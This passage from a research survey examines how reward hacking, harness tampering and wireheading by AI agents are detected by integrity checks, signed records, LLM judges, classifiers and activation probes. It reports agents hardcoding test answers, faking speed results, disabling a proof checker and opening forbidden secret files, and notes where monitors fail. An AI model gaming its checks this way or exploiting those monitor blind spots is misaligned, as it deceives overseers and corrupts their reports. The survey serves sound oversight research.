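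BenchShield therefore gives one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the run passed the checks that apply. "VectorExposed" means the task has a weakness but there is no evidence that the agent used it. "AgentViolation" means the agent used or attempted a forbidden route. "Inconclusive" means the evidence is missing or contradictory, or the system doesn't support the case. (The published pseudocode differs from this description, because it returns "Inconclusive" as soon as a run reaches a forbidden state.)

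The researchers tested the verdicts on 144 runs from 60 tasks.

| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no weakness exposed | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, weakness exposed | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a verdict other than "Inconclusive" in 126 runs, and 121 of those verdicts were correct, for a reported accuracy of 96 percent. Counting the 18 inconclusive runs as failures would lower the accuracy to 84 percent. No exploit received the verdict "Checked", but BenchShield flagged three honest agents for a violation.

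The evidence came from the infrastructure, including records of what the grader received and where the score came from. A model that read only transcripts did far worse. BenchShield also used language models to interpret some of the evidence, so the infrastructure records were not enough by themselves. The conditions were fairly controlled. The exploits were replays of recorded actions, the 34 safe runs used the tasks' own reference solutions, and the other honest agents had guidance from those solutions.

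Much of this should carry over to training coding agents, which often work in the same kind of container and are scored by the same kind of grader. BenchShield can check events as they happen, so a training system could withhold a suspect reward before the learning algorithm uses it. Checking during the run matters because half of the first exploit attempts in the researchers' corpus came after the agent was 60 percent of the way through its run. The sixth condition might matter even more in training, where one environment may host thousands of episodes and anything left behind by one episode could help the agent in the next.

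Cost would limit how much of the system a developer could use. The structural check takes under two minutes and needs no language model, but the full analysis costs $5 to $10 per run, or $500,000 to $1 million for 100,000 episodes. The method is also less useful for a game-playing agent that can only move a joystick, because such an agent has no files to read or grader to edit.

The "AgentViolation" verdict would also need careful interpretation, because it includes attempts that earn no reward. In one case, an agent wrote to a protected folder through the sandbox's own management software, but the grader rejected the result and gave no reward. A developer would want to know about such an attempt, even though it isn't reward gaming.

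### Rewards from a signed record

A training system can also base the reward only on protected evidence. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) describes such a system, which the company Cygnux Labs released as open source. The agent can act only through channels that record what it does. A separate program, which the agent can't reach, digitally signs each command and network request before it takes effect. At the end of the episode, the program also signs the final state of the services the agent worked with.

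A verifier with no network connection then checks the signatures and computes the reward from this record. If someone has altered the record, or if it has a gap, the reward is 0. Anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation, so a developer can audit a suspicious reward long after the episode.

Ghosh's system judges actions by their effects and ignores the wording of commands. Many different commands can open the same file, and some never mention its name, so the system uses a sensor that reports when anything opens a forbidden file. BenchShield, by contrast, reconstructs an agent's file edits from its tool calls and the text of its commands, and treats commands it can't interpret as a reason to withhold approval.

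In one experiment, three Claude models had to replace a leaked access key without opening a file that held other services' secrets. They opened it in 11 of 24 episodes: Haiku in 7 of 8, Sonnet in 3 of 8 and Opus in 1 of 8. They usually did so while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key. Some had filtered the forbidden file out of the search results, but the search still opened it. A grader that checked only whether the key had been replaced would have missed these violations.

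Ghosh then added a paragraph to the instructions that repeated the rule at this step and explained that filtering the output did not make the search acceptable. Violations fell to 0 of 24. This suggests that at least some agents had misunderstood the rule, so the signed record showed what they did but not why.

A protected record doesn't help if the grader scores it wrongly. Before release, each grader has to give full reward to every honest solution and no reward to any of a set of scripted cheats. The released tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. During development, one cheat that hid a secret by reversing it received full reward until Ghosh changed the grader. All the reported results come from test episodes, and Ghosh acknowledges that an agent trained against these graders might find other ways to cheat them. The company also offers other tasks under a commercial licence,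 so independent tests in a training run would be valuable.

### When agents may rewrite their own code

Checksums don't help much if the agent is supposed to change the code. Self-improving agents repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools, memory and tests. Nearly every round of improvement changes the checksum, so a monitor has to determine which changes are legitimate.

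*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) opens with an example of a large, mostly harmless update containing two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. The paper classifies such edits by the part of the process they affect, such as evaluation or record-keeping, and by the obligation they break, such as keeping records accurate or staying within permitted access.

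Real updates had no verified labels, so the researchers asked a language model to insert pairs of edits into recorded updates. The two edits in a pair had the same apparent purpose and location, but only one was tampering. When auditors were told which lines to judge, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was right 90.4 percent of the time. Finding the lines in a full update was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most tampering edits, 86.7 percent, but also flagged 9.3 percent of the harmless ones.

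The researchers then used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of five systems. The share of iterations it flagged ranged from 18.3 percent in AFlow, which searches for better workflows, to 84.6 percent in ADAS, which designs new agents. The definition of tampering doesn't depend on whether the agent intended to cheat or gained anything, so some of the flagged edits may have been ordinary mistakes, and these figures are not rates of cheating.

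False alarms could also account for a good part of the total. Luna flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits in the test set. If that rate held for real updates and the errors were independent, Luna would flag at least one harmless edit in 48 percent of updates that contained ten. The researchers checked a sample of its findings by hand, but the exact rates are much less certain than the result that the audit found suspect edits in every system.

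The audit also suggests that monitors should check each change before the system adopts it. In two systems that ran for 80 to 100 iterations, some suspect edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agent. The best agents contained an average of 5.2 such edits in one system and 3.5 in the other.

### Wireheading

Wireheading, in which an agent controls its own reward signal or its perception of that signal, overlaps with tampering but can be much harder to detect. The checksums and system-call traces that Shihab and colleagues use can reveal changes to code or to the delivered signal, but not that the agent has covered a camera.

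An integrity check can confirm only that the agent received R(o), the reward that the program computes from the observation o. If an agent places a picture of a finished task in front of the camera, o misrepresents the state of the task, but R(o) is still the correct output for o. Integrity checks pass because the program has the right hash, nobody has made an unauthorised system call, and recomputing the reward gives the same number.

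To detect this, a monitor needs evidence about the world that doesn't depend on the misleading sensor. For the hovering robot hand, either a pressure sensor in the fingers or a second camera would work. In a simulator, the monitor can read the object's position directly and calculate what the camera should show. But a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, and an ordinary fault could also cause it, so the monitor would also need a record of what the agent did just before the readings diverged.

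Other kinds of false perception need different evidence. Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a program that rewrites the observation after it leaves the environment. Comparing a protected log of what the environment sent with what the agent received would expose that change. It would miss a picture held in front of the camera, because the log would show the same image the agent received.

When a language model grades its own work and the grade is its reward, it can inflate that reward without any component malfunctioning. The evidence so has to come from an outside measure of quality, like the reference summaries that revealed the inflated grades in Africa and Ting's experiment. They argue that wireheading needs a different remedy from other reward hacking, because a better-specified reward isn't enough and the system has to be designed so that agents cannot gain control of their reward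 signals.

It is unclear whether Shihab and colleagues detected any wireheading that arose unprompted. They report 81.2 percent precision and 84.7 percent recall for wireheading but don't describe any episodes of it. The cases may well have come from Tampering Test, one of the environments they built to provoke gaming, since an agent that plays an Atari game or moves a simulated body normally has no access to the reward code. There must also have been few cases, because only roughly 47 episodes fell outside the three common categories. Even if all of them were wireheading, the margin of error for recall would be about 10 percentage points, not the 3 they report.

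*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) provides better evidence that wireheading can emerge from training when the opportunity is available. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, received an internal reward for satisfying simulated needs. The total they could earn from it had a proven upper limit, but they could refill the signal themselves. They learned to exploit this in both tasks, and the refillable signal was worse than having no such signal. A modest penalty for refilling it restored performance on the task.

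*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) sets out a way to detect interference with the reward signal. It compares agents that have a free reset action with agents that don't, in a small world where they have to find a key and open a door. The researchers label the behaviour "wireheading-like" if the agents perform at least 0.05 below agents trained on the task reward alone and the median number of resets per completed episode stays above 1 throughout the last tenth of training. Using both criteria makes sense because a weak agent could also perform poorly, and an agent might reset often without neglecting its task.

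In both experiments the researchers supplied the reset, so a detector only had to count how often the agent used a known action. Neither experiment tests whether a monitor could catch an agent that discovers its own way to control its reward during ordinary training. The robot hand learned on its own to hover in front of the camera, and some authors would count this as wireheading, but the accounts of that case don't mention an automated detector.

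### What isolation cannot settle

Developers can prevent much of this interference by keeping the agent away from the grader. Zheng and colleagues assessed six standard protections one at a time, including read-only files, restricted user accounts and a separate environment for the grader. The separate environment was the most effective, removing the weakness from 82 to 95 percent of affected tasks for each of the first four conditions. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found that separating the grader reduced successful cheating but did not end it, and that repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced it further.

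None of the six protections affected the fifth condition, failure handling, or the seventh, semantic adequacy. A programmer can fix failure handling by making sure the grader never accepts a crash or timeout as success. Semantic adequacy is harder to fix because it concerns whether an accepted result meets the purpose of the task, which depends on what the designer wanted and not on who had access to what.

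In one case, an agent had to write a program for marking answers to mathematics problems, run a small language model on those problems and report how well the model did. The agent submitted a marking program that relied on memorised answers, along with made-up results. It had written only to files it was allowed to change, so its actions broke none of the six structural conditions. BenchShield caught the violation because a language model compared the submitted files with a description of the task's purpose.

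## How well do monitors of language-model agents work?

A language model can make that kind of comparison because most of a coding agent's work is recorded as text, including its commands, the terminal output, the submitted program and usually its reasoning. A monitor can run extra tests on the program, give the transcript to a second language model, use a small classifier trained on earlier transcripts, or look for patterns in the agent's activations.

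### Hidden tests and file checks

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues tried the simplest checks on 154 hard programming problems. Each problem comes with a file of test cases and a script that runs them, and the agent can edit both. The researchers hid 30 percent of each problem's test cases, up to ten, from the agent. The first detector flags any program that passes the visible tests but fails some of the hidden ones, as a program that only reproduces the visible answers should. The second flags any change to the test file or the script.

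They collected 462 submissions from three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. Their breakdown of the results implies that the hidden tests flagged 14 submissions. Seven were gaming, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three were what they call heuristic solutions, such as a program that computes the answer for small inputs but returns a fixed answer for large ones.

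Human reviewers confirmed 14 cases of gaming in all, so the hidden tests had a precision and a recall of 50 percent. Of the seven cases the hidden tests missed, four passed every test. The other three failed even the visible tests, because Claude Code had hardcoded only some of the answers. A training monitor doesn't need to catch those three if an agent has to pass every test to earn any reward.

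The file check was less useful. Gemini CLI deleted the test script in five or six runs (the paper gives both numbers), but only after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up. In another run it edited the script to remove the time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this edit as reward hacking, although the submitted program was correct and passed the original script. No change to the test files on these problems earned an agent a score it didn't deserve.

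### A language model as judge

A judge model reads a record of the agent's work and decides whether it shows gaming. In EvilGenie, the judge receives the problem statement, the agent's final program and a list of illegitimate methods, such as reading the test file or returning fixed outputs for known inputs. It must quote its evidence and give a yes-or-no verdict.

Gabor and colleagues tried seven judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes, and GPT-5 made one, wrongly flagging a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter. The researchers concluded that judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little, though hidden tests could still be a first filter that needs little compute.

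The conclusion rests on very few cases. The paper counts 12 cases of gaming among the 308 submissions, though the rows of its table are consistent with 11, and only four of the cases were on problems with sound tests. A judge that catches half of all such cases would catch all four one time in sixteen. The reviewers also concentrated on submissions that at least one detector had flagged, so most gaming that no detector flagged would not be counted as a miss.

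The judges did much worse on nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or contain an error. GPT-5 made four mistakes on the 18 submissions for these problems, compared with one on the other 290. Both cases it missed involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge could not see the tests, so a program written to pass the incorrect test could look like an honest mistake.

Over all 308 submissions, the paper reports a miss rate of 16.7 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent for GPT-5. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had reported the same miss rate but a false positive rate of 4.6 percent. Gabor and colleagues suggest that METR's false positive rate was higher because its tasks were more complex, or because its judge's instructions didn't separate heuristic solutions from gaming.

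### Why a newer judge did worse than guessing

Zheng and colleagues got a very different result when they tested Claude Opus 5 as a judge for comparison with BenchShield. They gave it the task description, the agent's transcript and the result, but none of BenchShield's records of what happened inside the grading system. Its accuracy averaged 36.4 percent over three trials. By majority vote, it missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs. Those percentages only make sense if there were 40 runs of each kind (26 exploits missed and 25 honest runs flagged), although the paper can be read as saying there were 40 in total.

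The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 5 is much newer than GPT-4.1. The full BenchShield system also used Claude Opus 5 as its language model and did far better, though on different runs and under fairly controlled conditions. This suggests that the model could judge such evidence when given the right material.

The material the judge could read matters more. EvilGenie's judge had less of it, but in a programming contest the program itself usually reveals the gaming, because a list of memorised answers is easy to recognise. BenchShield's judge had to work out which of many actions could have affected the score. In one task, the agent had to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The agent tried to tamper with stored build files but gave up. It then used a setting in its submission to switch off part of the proof checker, and received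 full reward for an invalid proof. Both actions look suspicious in a transcript, but only the second affected the score.

Missing information can't fully explain the judge's errors. On an evenly divided sample, a judge with no useful information should be right about half the time. If the cases are independent, it would have about a 1 percent chance of getting 29 or fewer of 80 right. The judge therefore seems to have been wrong in a consistent way, possibly because it used a different definition than the annotators did. Zheng and colleagues point out that benchmarks disagree about whether to count a failed exploit, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit. Their annotators had a written specification for such cases, and a judge without it could disagree with them repeatedly.

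The selection of cases also favoured EvilGenie's judges. Nearly all of its submissions were honest, so a judge that called them all honest would have been right about 96 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues drew half their sample from known exploits, in tasks where agents worked through terminals and simulated services. Nobody has run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets of cases, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

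### One session at a time, or several together

The benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues has far more examples of gaming. Of its 517 sessions, 268 contain gaming and 249 are honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, under instructions to let the gaming emerge gradually and to make the honest sessions hard to recognise as honest, and human engineers then checked them. Each judge received one, five or ten sessions at a time and gave a yes-or-no verdict on each, so there was no threshold to set.

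GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 on single sessions and 0.63 on sessions in groups. These scores are macro F1, which normally means the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the gaming sessions and one for finding the honest sessions. On a set divided this evenly, flipping a coin would score about 0.50. The paper calls the score a "Detection Rate" and describes the second figure as detecting 63 percent of the hacks, but macro F1 is not the percentage of hacks detected.

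A judge can score below a coin flip if it is too cautious. If it flags 33 of the 268 gaming sessions, about one in eight, and no honest ones, its F1 is only 0.22 for gaming sessions because it misses so many. Its F1 for honest sessions is 0.68, so the average is 0.45. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on single sessions, with perfect precision and very low recall. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it received ten sessions together.

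Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions for each judge to find out why judges missed gaming. Some judges treated a session as harmless because the user had accepted the work, or because the agent was open about what it was doing. Others mistook degenerate solutions for ordinary poor engineering. Judges did better when they quoted the relevant code and compared it with what a legitimate solution would look like. Having other sessions to compare may encourage this.

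Scores also varied widely with the type of gaming. When judges detected gaming, they were fairly good at identifying changes to tests or code aimed at particular test cases, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.95. Scores for leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style ranged from 0 to 0.4. Identifying these types requires understanding what the user wanted, whereas the higher-scoring types leave recognisable patterns in the code.

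### Finding the offending command

A flag on a long session is more useful if it marks where the gaming happened. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether judges can locate gaming by agents that do machine-learning research. Each command in the transcript is numbered, and the judge must return the numbers of the commands that make up the gaming.

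The benchmark has 169 transcripts. In 41 of them, the agent gamed its task without being prompted to. For the other 128, the researchers had a language model, GLM-5.2, insert the gaming into a real transcript and adjust the later terminal output to match. In one example, an agent tasked with making a language model answer faster returned dummy text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

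The median transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of the gaming. The table gives the average precision, recall and F1 over the 169 transcripts. Each judge returned a list of commands, without a threshold.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
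| Kimi K3 | 56.6% | 54.1% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7% | 54.6% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7% | 38.4% | 39.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 33.0% | 32.3% |

Quite different judges can have an average F1 of about 65 percent. If each transcript has one offending command, a judge that always returns that command and one innocent one would have an F1 of 67 percent, and it would be very helpful to a reviewer. A judge that found exactly the right command in two-thirds of the transcripts and nothing relevant in the rest would have about the same average, but it would miss a third of the gaming.

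GLM-5.2 was the worst at finding the gaming, even though it had inserted most of it. This suggests that hiding an exploit in a long transcript is easier than finding one. However, the inserted cases may differ from real ones. An agent that games its task may write about its plan, but the agent's original reasoning presumably never mentions an exploit inserted afterwards.

Every transcript in HackBench contains gaming, so the results can't show how often a judge would wrongly flag an agent that did no gaming. The false positives counted in the table's precision figures are all harmless commands from transcripts that also contain gaming.

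### Small classifiers

Having a large model read every transcript during training gets expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) instead trained a network with about 14 million parameters on a laptop. They used Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of agents working in computer terminals, some of which were instructed to cheat.

The network turns each transcript into a list of 128 numbers, which can be treated as a point on a sphere. Each transcript also has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent received a reward, whether it gamed the task, and whether it had been told to. The training pushes two points further apart the more their labels differ. If R₁ and R₂ are the labels of two transcripts, the target distance is

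2 × (number of labels on which R₁ and R₂ differ) / 3.

For example, an agent that was told to game its task, did so, and got the reward has the labels (1, 1, 1). An agent that was given the same instruction but earned the reward honestly has (1, 0, 1), so the target distance between them is 2/3. The detector is a logistic regression on the 128 numbers. It adds them up with learned weights and converts the total into a probability of gaming.

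On 690 test transcripts from tasks not in the training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate, it caught 83 percent of the gaming. On the same cleaned test data, the dataset's language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.951 and caught 71 percent. Belenky and colleagues estimate that a judge costs about a cent per transcript and their classifier about a ten-thousandth of a cent. For 100,000 episodes, that would be about $1,000 for the judge and 10 cents for the classifier.

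The classifier depended heavily on what the agents had written about their work. When the researchers removed this text and kept the tool calls and terminal output, the AUROC fell to 0.621 and the share of gaming caught at the same false positive rate fell to 9 percent. A new network trained without the text reached an AUROC of 0.763 but caught only 23 percent. It responded to commands that inspected the grader or searched for secrets. The cases it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and reading files.

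In Terminal-Wrench, a language model rewrote the gaming agents' messages because they had often mentioned their instructions to cheat. Belenky and colleagues found that a third of the rewritten transcripts still referred to those instructions, and removed those transcripts. According to the dataset's description, only the gaming transcripts were rewritten, so a classifier could learn to recognise the rewriter's style. That would also explain why the classifier did so badly without the text.

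The classifier may be detecting an agent's stated intentions, or traces of its instructions, more than the exploit itself. Over half of the total influence on its score came from the first fifth of the transcript, whereas the agents in BenchShield's corpus typically began their exploits much later. However, the datasets are different, and agents told to cheat may well start sooner. A test on agents that began gaming without instructions would help show what the classifier detects.

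### Does the written reasoning help?

A judge that reads the whole transcript may depend less on the reasoning than the classifier does. On Terminal-Wrench as a whole, removing the reasoning lowered the share of gaming that judges caught from 62 to 44 percent, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. This drop is much smaller than the classifier's.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made a similar comparison with agents that had learned reward gaming through reinforcement learning. They started with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and versions of it that had been through character training, which teaches a model to follow written rules. One of the rules was never to game an evaluation. They then trained all the models in coding environments that rewarded gaming, and tested them on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and an agent can pass only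 by cheating.

Three monitors, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, scored each transcript. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2 percent of honest episodes. The honest episodes were successful attempts at the original, solvable tasks by models before the training that rewarded gaming. The two sets of tasks were short programming problems and repairs to real software projects.

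| | Short problems | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest episodes used to set the threshold | 187 | 596 |
| Gaming episodes by gpt-oss-20b | 232 | 332 |
| Gaming episodes by character-trained models | 294 | 428 |

Letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning made no difference for Sonnet and Opus. With the reasoning, Haiku caught a larger share of the gaming on the short problems but a smaller share on the software repairs. Without the reasoning, Haiku caught 86 percent of gpt-oss-20b's gaming on the short problems but only 61 percent of the character-trained models'. In the other conditions on these problems, the monitors caught most of the gaming by both kinds of model.

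On the software repairs, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' gaming than of the other models', mostly because the character-trained models gamed different tasks, on which the exploits were harder to spot. On the 70 tasks where every model had gamed the tests, the monitors caught about the same share for each, so there is little sign that the character-trained models had learned to hide their gaming better.

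Fixing the false positive rate makes the monitors easier to compare, because otherwise a monitor can catch more gaming just by flagging more episodes. However, 2 percent of 187 episodes is fewer than four, so the threshold for the short problems depends on the few honest episodes that look most suspicious. The actual false positive rate could easily be under 1 percent or close to 5 percent. The models' honest work might also look different after the training, and the monitors would then flag more or less than 2 percent of it.

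These results are consistent with the classifier's dependence on reasoning, because a large language model can recognize without an explanation that a command special-cases a test, while a small network trained on only a few thousand transcripts has learned much less that would help it do so. Haiku's results show that the kind of task matters too, so a developer would have to test each monitor on their own tasks, with and without reasoning.

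### Probes and early warning

A probe is a small classifier that takes the agent's activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. An attention probe also learns which parts of a text to weight most, which helps if the evidence is in a few words of a long transcript. Both require little extra computation because the agent has already computed the activations.

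*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) used linear probes and two other methods to look for signs of gaming before it became common. It measured three abilities of the model, together called PRIME: assessing whether a program solves the task, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying an exploit that explains any difference between the two.

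In their main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems with flawed tests that left three exploits open. In one, a program could return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A second, complete set of tests measured the true objective. The researchers counted a program as gaming if it passed at least 80 percent of the flawed tests and less than 10 percent of the complete ones.

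The warning signal comes from asking the model questions. At regular points in training, the researchers showed it a fixed collection of gaming programs and asked about each of the three parts. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least a 4:

Φ = (programs with all three grades ≥ 4) / (all programs in the collection).

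Gaming became established at about training step 164, when at least a quarter of the model's own programs were gaming in two consecutive evaluations. The PRIME score had passed 0.35 at about step 124, giving about 40 steps of warning. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. They report that the order of events is the same for nearby thresholds, but a developer starting a new training run wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use.

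The PRIME score also helped predict later gaming in ways the current rate of gaming did not. Beigi and colleagues compared 200 checkpoints from before gaming was established. When less than 5 percent of a model's programs were gaming but its PRIME score was high, the rate 20 steps later was 37 percent. When 15 to 30 percent were gaming but the score was low, the later rate was 25 percent. A monitor that relied on the current rate would have wrongly predicted more gaming in the second group.

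Asking the model directly also revealed more than reading its reasoning from training. In about a third of the cases where the model could identify the exploit when asked, its written reasoning had not mentioned it. The model was not necessarily hiding the exploit, since a model can answer a question about something it didn't consider while working.

A model can have a high score without currently gaming its reward. In a further experiment, the researchers switched one copy of the model to rewards from the complete tests at step 180. Gaming fell from 40 to 3 percent of its programs, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, gaming was established again within 22 steps. The score therefore seems to measure an ability that the model will use if the reward allows it. An alarm set at 0.35 would keep sounding after a developer had repaired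 the tests, even though the model was behaving well.

The activation probes give a separate signal. To build one, Beigi and colleagues took the average activations for answers with high grades and subtracted the average for answers with low grades. The result is a direction v, and the score for a new set of activations h is how far they lie along it:

s = (v · h) / ‖v‖.

The researchers recorded the activations just before the model began to answer. The probes predicted high grades for assessing correctness with an AUROC of 0.86, for predicting the tests' verdict with an AUROC of 0.90, and for identifying exploits with an AUROC of 0.85. These figures measure how well the probes predict the graders' marks, not how well they detect gaming. Removing the three directions from the model's activations lowered the rate of gaming by 26 percentage points and hardly affected its coding accuracy elsewhere.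 This is evidence that the directions contribute to gaming.

The probe signals appeared four to seven steps before the corresponding signals from direct questions. But the researchers calculated the probe directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after gaming was established, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A developer couldn't have had these probes in time to use them in the same run and would need directions from an earlier run. It is unclear how well those would transfer.

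The direct questions have a related limitation, because the collection of gaming programs relies on exploits the researchers already knew about. The share of programs that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then fell, while the share that passed the flawed tests went on to reach 86 percent. A developer who had the complete tests might have noticed the two measures diverging at about the same time as the PRIME score rose. The score would be most valuable where no such tests exist, but the experiments don't cover that case.

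*SimHack* (2026) aims to give an even earlier warning, before training starts, by predicting t₅₀, the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are gaming. The prediction is a probability distribution over training steps, because chance affects what an agent tries and learns. Testing the starting model for gaming isn't enough, because the same model can begin gaming at very different times under different training set-ups. A model that hardly ever games at first may also discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it.

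## Who decides which episodes count as gaming?

Checking a forecast of when half of an agent's attempts will be gaming requires deciding which attempts are gaming. Precision and recall depend on the same decision, because they compare a detector's flags with a set of labels. In published work, the labels come from human experts, language models, the detectors themselves, or tasks that an agent can pass only by gaming. All of these sources produce some wrong labels. Label errors unrelated to the detector's own errors usually lower its measured accuracy, while errors that the detector shares raise it.

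### Three experts and 2,156 episodes

Shihab and colleagues trained agents with five algorithms (PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow) in 15 environments, with ten random seeds per combination. They recorded the agents' states and actions, the proxy reward and the score for the true objective. Three experts with long experience of identifying reward hacking independently labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes. They judged about 459 of the labelled episodes (21.3 percent) to be gaming.

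Shihab and colleagues left the other 13,091 episodes unlabelled because of the cost. Careful labelling took roughly 800 hours for *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents. Three annotators independently labelled each trajectory after reading every screenshot, thought and action, and the total also includes a further review and a second check of the hard cases. Three experts spending only five minutes each on an episode would need about 3,300 hours between them to label the 13,091 episodes.

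The paper doesn't describe what the experts saw, which could have been a video, a list of actions, or the proxy reward and the true score. If they saw both scores, they may have called an episode gaming because the ratio between them looked wrong. The specification-gaming detector measures that same ratio, so it would agree with the experts partly because both used the same evidence. Experts who watched only a video would be a more independent check, but they could miss tampering that leaves no visible trace. It is also unclear whether the experts knew which episodes the detectors had flagged, or whether they were the same three researchers who helped define the true objectives.

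### What a kappa of 0.847 means

The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.847 for the experts' labels. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the share of episodes on which they agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two experts each call 21.3 percent of the episodes gaming, but pick them at random. They will both say "gaming" for 0.213² of the episodes and both say "honest" for 0.787², so pₑ is about 66 percent. A kappa of 0.847 then means that

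pₒ = 0.66 + 0.847 × 0.34 ≈ 0.95.

The two experts agree on about 95 percent of the episodes and disagree on about 110. If each of them flags the same number, their verdicts look like this:

| | Expert B: gaming | Expert B: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: gaming | 404 | 55 |
| Expert A: honest | 55 | 1,642 |

Most of the episodes the two experts agree on are honest ones. Of the 459 episodes that expert A labels as gaming, expert B disagrees on 55, or 12 percent. If we treated expert A as a detector and scored A's labels against B's, precision and recall would both be 88 percent. A detector that copied one expert perfectly would get the same scores against the other.

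Kappa depends heavily on the base rate, so values from different studies are hard to compare. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two language models judged 1,258 runs. They agreed on 93.6 percent, slightly less than the experts here, but their kappa was higher, at 0.872. Both judges labelled 681 of the runs, over half, as gaming, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 50 percent. If 3 percent of episodes were gaming, raters who agreed on 95 percent of them all would have a kappa of only about 0.14.

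Cohen's kappa is also a measure for two raters, and this study had three. Shihab and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which can handle three raters, for their language-model labels, but they don't explain how they applied Cohen's kappa to the three experts. They may have averaged the kappas of the three pairs. If so, the experts disagreed on more than 110 episodes. When three experts split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so an average disagreement of 5.1 percent per pair means the experts split on about 7.7 percent of the episodes, or 166.

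The paper doesn't describe how the researchers settled those splits for the reinforcement-learning episodes. In the language-model part of the study, at least two of the three annotators had to agree, and the researchers may have used the same rule here. The choice of rule matters because counting an episode as gaming if any expert flagged it would give 166 more gaming episodes than requiring all three to flag it, and the study has only about 459 in total.

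### Tampering and intent

Agreement varied between the six categories. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the study's percentages, based on the assumption that each kappa was calculated from two experts' yes-or-no answers for one category over all 2,156 episodes.

| Category | Kappa | Episodes in the category | Episodes in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireheading | 0.902 | Few | Unknown |
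| Specification gaming | 0.891 | 183 | 37 |
| Exploitation patterns | 0.879 | Few | Unknown |
| Reward tampering | 0.823 | Few | Unknown |
| Proxy optimisation | 0.812 | 143 | 50 |
| Objective misalignment | 0.756 | 86 | 40 |

Shihab and colleagues say agreement on wireheading was high because it is concrete. An expert can check a log to see whether the agent modified its reward signal. For objective misalignment, an expert has to distinguish an agent with the wrong aim from one that is not very good yet. Two experts can watch the same roundabout route and disagree about whether the designer would have accepted it, because the trajectory doesn't include that information.

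This explanation doesn't fit every row. Whether an agent tampered with its reward is also a question of fact, yet the experts agreed less about it than about specification gaming. They may have found it hard to separate tampering from wireheading, since the study's definitions overlap. The three rare categories also have only about 47 episodes in total. If 22 episodes were wireheading, one disputed episode would change the kappa by 0.023, the entire gap between the kappas for wireheading and exploitation patterns.

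Other studies have also found that people agree more readily on whether something went wrong than on what kind of thing it was. For *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detectors for code-writing models, an outside annotator checked the labels of 305 trajectories without seeing the verdicts of the model that had judged them. The annotator agreed with the final labels on gaming in 97.0 percent of cases, but on the exact category in only 78.5 percent. Most category disagreements were about closely related exploits, such as bypassing the evaluation and tampering with the tests. In *ATBench* (2026), which covers agent safety more generally, three graduate students matched the final labels 84.7 percent of the time on the harm an agent caused, but only 67.3 percent on how it had failed. A detector that has to name the category will therefore be marked wrong on some cases where people also disagree.

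### When the detectors do the labelling

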